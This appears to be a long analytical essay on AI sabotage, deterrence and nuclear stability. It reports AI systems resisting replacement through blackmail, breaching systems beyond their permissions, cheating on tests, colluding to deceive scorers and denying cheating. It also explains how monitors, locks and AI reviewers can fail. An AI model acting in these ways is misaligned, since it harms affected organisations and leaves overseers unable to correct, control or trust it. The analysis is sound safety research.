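Accidents at data centres are a natural test of how much damage sabotage would do. Threats against major sites would be more believable if a fire or a long power cut at one set a frontier model back by months than if the developer resumed training somewhere else within days. Companies know how long their past interruptions lasted, so they could estimate the damage from sabotage better than any outside analyst.

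How often governments are surprised by a rival's AI progress also matters. R1 is evidence against the quality of American intelligence on Chinese AI, although one case from early 2025 is weak evidence of how well the agencies do now. If officials accurately described the next few leading Chinese models before their release, a threat to stop a dangerous one would be more credible. If a frontier model were trained on scattered or modest hardware, such a threat would be less credible, because the largest data centres would no longer be a good guide to where dangerous models were being trained.

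Some of the best evidence that a state can disrupt a rival's AI project will stay hidden. A government can parade its missiles without making them less useful, but if it proves that it has access to a rival's network, the rival will look for the intruder and shut it out. A state may therefore be able to disrupt a project but have no safe way to convince anyone of this beforehand. It can much more easily show that it is able to bomb data centres, but between nuclear powers such an attack carries the greatest risk of war.

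## Whether an AI system can itself be deterred or locked

A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project is trying to influence people, who can weigh the threat and change their plans. But an AI system may do harm that nobody planned. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the incident raised, for the first time, the prospect of hostile acts by AI "without a political decision behind them". Threats can make governments more careful, but they cannot influence the AI. To restrain the AI itself, people would have to give it a reason to hold back or build it so that it cannot act without permission.

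### What a threat to an AI would need

A threat works only on someone who has something to lose, believes the threat is real and expects to be safe after complying. All three conditions are doubtful for AI.

Safety after complying is a problem because companies routinely replace their models, including obedient ones. Suppose an AI would gain 10 by disobeying, and a shutdown would cost it 100. If p is the chance of a shutdown after it disobeys and q the chance after it obeys, the threat deters when

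(p − q) × 100 > 10

If an AI has a 95% chance of being replaced when it disobeys and no chance when it obeys, the threat of replacement easily outweighs the gain from disobeying. But if the company will probably replace the model anyway, with a 90% chance even when it obeys, disobeying adds only 5 percentage points to the risk, and the threat no longer outweighs the gain.

There is some evidence that models can act as if they have something to lose. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, where in one run it read emails suggesting that it would soon be shut down. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model committed blackmail and other misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios, most often when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. The prospect of shutdown therefore provoked the kind of misconduct that a deterrent threat is meant to prevent.

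Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company has fully removed the behaviour from newer models. That makes them safer, but a model that doesn't try to avoid shutdown can't be deterred by the threat of it. Models may still have other motives for misbehaving. In simulations published in July 2026, Anthropic found models acting against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model.

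A model also has good reason to doubt that a threat is real, because developers constantly test models in invented situations. If the AI in the example thinks it is 95% likely to be in a harmless test, its expected loss is only 5, even if punishment is certain when the situation is real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that after one agent reached real systems during a test, the UK's AI Security Institute was not sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

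### Experiments with warnings

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) came close to testing a threat directly. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. Without a warning, models cheated 33.0% of the time. The rate fell to 8.5% under the harshest instructions, which listed forbidden acts and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and warnings made four models cheat more.

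The harshest instructions combined a threat with clearer rules, so the large fall may be due mostly to a clearer statement of what the user wanted, not to deterrence. The threat also concerned success at the task, which the models were already pursuing. It is much harder to find a penalty that would deter a model when cheating helps it succeed.

Punishing one agent also seems to do little to deter others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, which could see their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The agents seem to have learned mainly that the trick existed, whereas a person who sees a colleague dismissed for fraud learns that fraud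 is risky. But rejection is a mild penalty, so the experiments don't rule out that a harsher one would work.

### Rights as a reason to keep the peace

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think punishment is the wrong approach. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) considers an AI of roughly human ability that can plan and has goals its owner doesn't share. They regard today's systems as too weak for this analysis, because an owner can turn them off. A system that could overpower humanity without risk would be beyond the reach of any law.

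Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. An AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is less useful to the owner than a replacement that shares 80%, so the owner has a strong reason to replace it. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which gives humans a reason to act first. The company gets most of the benefit of a shutdown, but the AI might retaliate against anyone who could help the company.

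Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace than at war. The numbers below are invented, and the humans' result is listed first.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

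Attacking gives either side a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Legal penalties add little deterrence, because the AI already expects to be shut down. Promising never to shut it down wouldn't help much either, because the AI has no reason to believe that humans will keep the promise as it becomes more capable.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But people and AI systems could make many small bargains, such as trading computing power for a cancer cure. A war would end this trade. If future trade is worth 4 to each side, lasting peace is worth 7, more than the 5 from a surprise attack.

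Fear could still cause a war in this example, because a side that is sure the other will attack does better by attacking too. If x is the chance that the other side attacks, peace is worth 7 × (1 − x) and attacking is worth 5 × (1 − x) + x. Keeping the peace is the better choice when

x < 2/3

If trade is worth only 2.5, the threshold falls to one-third. Trade makes both sides less nervous, as well-protected missiles did in the Cold War, but each still has to judge the other's intentions.

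The argument also works only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer that even an AI that is better at everything may gain by leaving some work to humans and spending its time on more valuable tasks. This could make trading with humans better than ignoring them, but the AI might still gain more by taking their power stations and chips. If a successful attack were worth 20 instead of 5, trade would have to be worth more than 17 to prevent it.

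Rights could also make an AI more dangerous, since it could use its income to buy computing power until it no longer needed peace with humans. But a court could take away an AI's property, which would make ordinary penalties more effective. Salib and Goldstein accept that such rights are "not a panacea" and see them as a foundation for legal duties. Few people have checked their reasoning with other models. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, which builds on their work, found almost no other formal analysis of conflict between humans and AI.

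### Asking a future AI to punish cheats

Another proposal would use a future AI to deter people from breaking a treaty on superintelligence. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) expects any such treaty to be fragile, because a developer that broke it could gain enormously. He wants broad public agreement that anyone who breaks the treaty should lose more than they gained. A later superintelligence would probably find this agreement in its training data. If it had roughly human ideas of fairness, it might punish the people who had cheated to create it, or refuse to reward them.

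Suppose a developer would gain 100 by cheating if its AI ignored the agreement and lose 50 if the AI enforced it. The developer is deterred only if it thinks enforcement is more than 67% likely. Raising the penalty to 400 lowers that figure to 20%. But an AI that imposes severe penalties on people on its own judgement is close to what most people mean by loss of control. It might also punish the wrong side if each accused the other of cheating.

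A developer could try to avoid punishment by training its AI to obey only the developer. Manheim replies that an AI with no regard for promises would be a disaster for its creators too. Even if he is right, a government that expects its rival to build such an AI first might take the risk anyway. Manheim concedes that his proposal is not enough to ensure safety. Its main advantage is that it costs almost nothing and needs no new institution.

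### Locks on weights and chips

An AI company can imitate PALs, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, by encrypting a model's weights and requiring several people to approve any access to them. Another possibility is hardware licensing, in which a chip would run only while it had a valid licence.

These measures can stop a thief, but they are less useful against the model itself. A nuclear weapon stays locked for nearly its whole life, whereas a model has to be unlocked whenever it is in use. Licensing also works only if a runaway system can't find chips that run without a licence. Even on licensed chips, a system might keep running for up to seven days before a weekly licence expired. An hourly licence would stop it sooner, but a brief fault in the licensing service could then cut off every legitimate user.

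Once a model is running, the locks that matter are limits on the data, websites and tools it may use. Models got past several such limits in 2026. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal project. It bypassed access controls on a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and obtained non-public data, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026).

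In October Anthropic described several smaller cases from its own tests and internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its web tool. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds that some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. The company judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

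Anthropic had already disclosed four more serious incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other cases as severe. Most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to misbehave in this way, so four in 481 million is not the rate at which it does so when it can.

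None of these cases shows an AI trying to escape or seize power. Anthropic found that in the four incidents Claude kept to its assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence or worked with other agents. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), the journalist Sam Biddle compares such incidents to a guided missile veering off course and objects to treating them as signs of bad intentions. He adds that nobody has clearly explained how a language model could end humanity.

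That is a fair reading of what happened, but a missile that meets a barrier does not look for another way in. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. The models behaved more like an overzealous officer than a disloyal one. A lock has to stop both kinds of officer, though an overzealous one has no reason to attack the lock unless it blocks the task.

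### A second person, or a second model

The usual AI counterpart of the two-person rule for nuclear weapons is a human who approves an agent's actions. This works only if the human has time to check them and can tell when one is wrong.

If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each check takes 30 seconds, a reviewer would need nearly 17 hours to check them all. Companies therefore need software to choose which actions a human sees. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The human can investigate only the problems that the classifier detects.

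Human reviewers also make mistakes. Sam Biddle cites a CNN report that in spring 2026 an American military analyst used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. The person supervising the model did not catch the error before the military began to act on it.

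Asking the model what it did is not a reliable check either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

A second AI can check far more actions than a person can, but its errors may not be independent of the first one's. In Vaid's experiments with networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If two agents each cheated 2% of the time independently, both would cheat in 0.04% of cases. If the second instead cheated 44% of the time once the first had, both would cheat in 0.88% of cases, 22 times as often. Vaid's agents were working on tasks, not guarding each other, so a dedicated reviewer might do better.

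The attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how isolation can fail. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. An AI reviewer that the agents can message is a poor substitute for a second officer. A model from another developer that has no contact with the agents would probably be more independent.

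### How often agents break the rules

For an AI agent, the equivalent of the always/never requirement is to always finish permitted tasks and never use forbidden means. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents use forbidden means. Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

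| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order of the best models is uncertain, because Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan paid for the tests itself, though it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

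Even the lowest rate, 0.8%, is high by the standards of nuclear engineering. If real work resembled the test, a company whose agents carried out 100,000 tasks a day would see about 800 cheats daily at that rate. Nearly all would presumably be harmless, so the figure is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such cheating is a warning about situations where more is at stake. Vaid's results give this argument some support, since 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. But the new problem was not dangerous, and nobody has shown that a model's cheating rate predicts whether it would cause a disaster.

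### Shutting a system down

An AI agent keeps working when left unattended, whereas a nuclear weapon normally does nothing. Preventing harm may therefore depend on shutting the agent down, which the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to do. A shutdown works only if somebody notices the problem in time, the order reaches every copy, and the system doesn't resist.

The 2026 incidents are most worrying on the first of these conditions, because even a perfect switch would not have helped while nobody knew there was anything to stop. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) notes that OpenAI took three months to disclose the breach. One of Anthropic's four incidents dated from January, but the company's first search missed it and staff found the transcripts only in August.

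A company can reach every copy of a model more easily when it runs the model on its own servers than when anyone can download the weights. No developer can recall all the copies of a model with downloadable weights, and the four such models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Whether a model would resist being shut down is harder to judge. The 2025 blackmail tests showed that a model could oppose its own replacement in a simulation, but none of Anthropic's four incidents involved Claude resisting a shutdown.

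The people in charge must also be willing to use the switch. Suppose that stopping a popular model for a day would cost its owner $50 million, and that the disaster it might prevent would cause $10 billion in damage. A shutdown is worthwhile for society if the chance of the disaster is above 0.5%. But if the owner would have to pay only $1 billion of the damage, it has a financial reason to wait until the chance is above 5%.

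Companies can avoid some of these decisions by removing the opportunity for harm. After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live web access in all its internal tests, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). Like ending the Air Force's airborne alert, this can prevent a whole class of accidents without relying on anyone to respond in time. Cutting off web access is much harder to do for customers, who often want an agent because it can use the web.

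## Whether AI and sabotage threats would make nuclear war more likely

Some of the larger measures against dangerous AI, unlike cutting an AI agent off from the web, could alarm a nuclear-armed rival. Governments that race to build AI first, or threaten to sabotage each other's projects, might avoid an AI disaster but cause a nuclear war. AI could expose the forces that states rely on for retaliation, or mislead officials during a crisis. An attack on an AI project could also provoke the victim into striking back.

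In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that whether AI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the AI race. Like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, they think the winner could not dominate rivals whose retaliatory forces survived. But if those forces became vulnerable, everyone would be in danger whoever won, because states would take desperate steps to keep their ability to retaliate.

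### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A state could disarm a nuclear rival by destroying all its weapons at once, cutting them off from their commanders, or shooting down whatever the rival launched. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make any of these methods reliable.

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, which the ocean distorts. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, from sensors that detect the magnetic effect of a steel hull, and from satellite radar images of a submarine's wake. Underwater drones could help with the search, but most can't operate for long, and covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. A defender can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers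 as a decoy. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, it could not have destroyed them all at once.

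In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine much faster change. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's progress by 2040. The last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but the science would already be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires. This is a thought experiment rather than a forecast. A navy would still have to build and deploy the new sensors, and AI could also speed up research on hiding submarines.

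Missiles on trucks, which Russia and China use, may be easier for AI to find. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and pictures of the launchers China displays at parades can be used to train an AI system. But an attacker has to know where a launcher will be when the warhead arrives.

Suppose the attacker's information is 30 minutes old when the warhead arrives, and a mobile launcher drives at 60 km/h. The launcher could be anywhere within 30 km, an area of about 2,800 km². If one warhead destroys any launcher within 5 km, covering that area takes at least 36 warheads. Cutting the delay to ten minutes reduces the number to four, but doubling the launcher's speed then raises it to 16. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, which helps the attacker. The defender can cover roads with netting, build decoy trucks, or move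 the launchers at night, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

### Missile defence and command networks

Missile defences have less than 30 minutes to detect, track and hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Decoys are usually cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them. AI could help tell decoys from warheads, but a rival can disguise its missile tests to spoil the AI's training data. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

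An imperfect missile defence is more useful to a state that has struck first, because fewer warheads are left to retaliate. A system that stops 90% of warheads would let through about 30 out of 300, but if a first strike had left the rival with only five, it would have a 59% chance of stopping them all. Improvements in first-strike weapons and missile defences that look harmless separately could therefore be threatening together.

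AI might also help an attacker disable a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Bombs are poorly suited to this because some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground and the American system has more than 150 parts. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. Such an attack might delay the rival's orders long enough for the attacker to hunt down its weapons. But the attacker can't safely test its software on the real network, because the rival could mistake the test for the start of a war.

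Even a successful attack on NC3 might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. By most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond.

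### Why a probable success may not be enough

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 33% chance of destroying all 110. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

The attacker also has to trust its own information. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Suppose the system reports a 99% chance of complete success, but the president thinks there is a 10% chance that decoys have fooled it and the attack would fail. The chance of success is then about 89%. If disarming the rival has a value of 50 and suffering retaliation has a value of −1,000, attacking makes sense only when the chance of failure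 is below about 5%. Here it is about 11%, and nobody can rehearse such an attack to reduce the doubt.

Leaders may also hold back from attacking for moral and political reasons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons.

These arguments are weaker in a crisis, when a leader may think war is coming anyway. Most academic theorists think a partial advantage is nearly worthless, because the surviving weapons could still devastate the attacker. The American government has long disagreed. It considers losing two cities very different from losing 20, and has aimed its weapons at enemy nuclear forces to limit the damage.

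Suppose that a rival could destroy 20 cities if it struck first, but only 10 after absorbing a first strike. A leader who cared only about the number of cities lost would strike first if the chance of the rival attacking was above 50%. If AI improved the leader's first strike so that the rival could destroy only two cities afterward, the threshold would fall to 10%. The rival can make the same calculation and has more reason to fire early. AI could therefore make a crisis much more dangerous even if it fell far short of giving its owner dominance.

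### What frightened states might do

Some ways of protecting nuclear weapons make accidents more likely. Launchers that drive faster crash more often, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior commanders decide when to fire. Goldstein and Salib suggest that more countries might build "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically unless someone regularly cancels the launch. If operators had to cancel the launch every day and failed one day in a million, the risk of an accidental launch would be about 0.04% a year. That is close to the superforecasters' estimate for any nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people, which is about 0.05% a year.

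The danger depends on whether AI improves faster than rivals can adapt. Rivals would see millions of underwater sensors being installed over several years, but they would not see a sudden improvement in software that analyses existing satellite images. A rival that didn't know about the improvement would do nothing to protect itself, while one that suspected an improvement might take dangerous precautions even if there had been none.

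AI could also make non-nuclear wars more common even if nuclear deterrence held. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with a large lead in AI to win proxy wars more easily and perhaps to start more of them. They think this need not greatly raise the risk of nuclear war if that country avoids invading nuclear-armed countries.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an AI error in ordinary intelligence work, rather than in a warning system, already brought the United States close to a confrontation with another nuclear power. The error was the mistaken report, mentioned earlier, of nuclear weapons parts on a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026), who broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote that the ship was in the Middle East and that the report circulated in the American military during the war with Iran.

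According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot apparently combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write this up in the military's usual format, which seems to have made the claim look reliable. Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship.

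Officials stopped the operation after they examined the underlying intelligence more closely and found the chatbot's mistake. One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war" (also reported in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

Boarding a cargo ship is still far from nuclear war, since China would have had to respond with force and both governments would then have had to let the fighting escalate. But the way the error spread is worrying. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers checked their screens against independent sensors within minutes. In this case, the second use of AI made the report look better without checking its content, and forces were moving before anyone went back to the evidence.

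An official inquiry could establish whether the closer look was a routine step or the result of one person's suspicion. The difference matters because a routine check would have worked as intended, though late, whereas a lucky suspicion might not recur. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access. The senators also cited reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated geographical data for a strike on Minab, in Iran. The material they released does not independently establish either failure.

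### AI in early warning

The Pentagon is mostly using AI outside its nuclear forces. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) found that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the department was using AI to help protect NC3 from cyberattacks. That makes a computer-ordered launch less likely in the near future, but it does not prevent errors that begin in intelligence analysis, like the one about the Chinese ship.

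*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes both risks and benefits of using AI to detect missile launches. Developers would have to train the system largely on simulated attacks, because almost no real ones exist, and an enemy might hack or deceive it. But AI that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, and it would not get tired or angry as human officers do.

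Much depends on how people work with the system. The article describes experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants a computer aid that was usually but not always right. On a monitoring task, these participants did worse than people without an aid. They showed what psychologists call automation bias, missing events that the aid missed and following its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable information contradicted it.

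A better detector could therefore increase the danger. Suppose an officer receives ten false alarms a year and believes 1% of them, so he passes on one false warning every ten years. A new AI system cuts the false alarms to one a year, but the officer trusts it so much that he believes 20% of them. He now passes on a false warning once every five years. If training kept his error rate at 1%, he would do so only once a century.

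### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each model assessed its opponent, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose to give in or withdraw.

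AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) summarises the main result as language models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". The figure is the share of games in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, not the share of individual decisions. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a 17% chance of nuclear use on each turn would produce that figure. All-out nuclear attacks were rare.

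In an earlier study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models each run eight fictional countries for 14 turns, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular actions. Without a human comparison like this, it is hard to know whether a high rate of nuclear use is due to the models or to the game.

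The models' choices in these studies also had no real consequences, and the models may have detected that the scenario was a game. The results are a good reason not to let a language model decide on its own whether to use nuclear weapons, but they are much weaker evidence about how a president would act after reading a model's advice.

### Whether leaders would hand over the decision

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. An American law passed for 2025 calls for keeping a human involved in the decision, and the American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 to keep it under human control. The article also argues that politicians are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission may order a launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related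 requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions.

This argument is convincing about formal authority in countries that feel secure, but less so for a government that expects to lose its leaders or its weapons in the first minutes of a war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate because it doubts its forces would survive. Russia has already pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. Better American methods of finding other countries' weapons could therefore encourage those countries to automate them, even if the United States never automated its own.

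AI Frontiers warns that AI could make people more likely to start a nuclear war. It says hypersonic weapons with AI-enabled guidance can manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before being detected. A leader who once had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and decide how to respond might have less than ten. With so little time, a leader who kept full authority might still do little more than approve a computer's recommendation.

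### Retaliation for sabotage

A state could also start a war by trying to stop a dangerous AI project. *Against racing to AGI* finds that both racing and deterring a race risk escalation. A state that fears permanent domination may attack before its rival finishes, but carrying out a threat of sabotage can also lead to war. The paper does not estimate which danger is greater. It favors international cooperation, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence.

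The danger of sabotage depends heavily on the method. A cyberattack leads to nuclear war only if the victim identifies the attacker, retaliates with force, and the fighting then escalates. If the chances are 70%, 20% and 2%, the risk is

0.7 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.28%

The victim of a missile strike on a data centre would almost certainly know who launched it. If the chance of retaliation is 70% and the chance that retaliation escalates is 5%, the strike carries a 3.5% risk of escalation, about as much as 12 such cyberattacks. These numbers are invented, but the missile strike would be riskier than a cyberattack under any plausible numbers.

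A saboteur could also hit systems it didn't mean to threaten. A cloud company may serve both an AI developer and the armed forces, and some countries use the same command networks for conventional and nuclear weapons. A victim that found an intruder in those networks might think a first strike was coming. The saboteur could reduce this risk by avoiding systems connected to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but it may not know which ones are.

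The victim would also fear nuclear war, which would give it reason to hold back. In May 2025 India and Pakistan struck each other's territory and stopped within days, which is evidence that an attack on a nuclear power's homeland need not lead to nuclear war. But this is only one case, and neither country thought the other was about to gain permanent dominance.

Suppose that without threats of sabotage there is an 80% chance of an all-out AI race, and that such a race has a 5% chance of causing nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war from a race is then 4%. Suppose that threats halve the chance of a race, which reduces this risk to 2%, but that states sometimes carry them out. Four cyberattacks, each with a 0.28% chance of causing nuclear war, would bring the total to about 3.1%, which is still below the original 4%. A single missile strike would bring it to about 5.5%, so the threats would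 make nuclear war more likely overall. A government might accept even this higher risk if it thought that the threats prevented a worse AI disaster.

### Evidence that could rank the dangers

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that there is too little evidence to judge empirically how AI affects nuclear risk. The ship incident shows that AI errors in intelligence can already cause military forces to move. The evidence for dangers to second-strike forces and from sabotage is still mainly argument, but these dangers could be larger, since one event is little basis for estimating how often such intelligence errors will lead to war.

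Errors in intelligence would be the easiest for the military to measure. Inspectors general could sample reports written with AI, count the serious mistakes, and record when somebody caught each one. It would be reassuring if reviewers caught nearly all of them before the reports circulated, and alarming if they often caught them only after forces had moved. Commanders could also insert false alarms into exercises and compare how officers responded with and without an AI aid.

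Navies can test how vulnerable their submarines are by hunting them with the newest methods. They would keep the results secret, but outsiders could watch how nuclear powers behaved. If several of these powers began building decoys, dispersing launchers or delegating launch authority soon after an advance in AI, it would probably mean they had lost some confidence in their ability to retaliate.

Sabotage is the hardest to study, because the most informative event would be an attack on a nuclear power's AI project. War games with serving officials could at least show whether teams treat a cyberattack on a data centre as espionage or an act of war, and how much their answer changes when the attack also disrupts a military network. Researchers could also ask forecasters to estimate the chance of nuclear war in three scenarios: an unrestricted race, threats of sabotage, and agreed limits on AI.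 In the Carnegie Endowment's workshops, forecasts for a single crisis differed by twenty orders of magnitude, so each person's ranking of the three scenarios would be more useful than the numbers.
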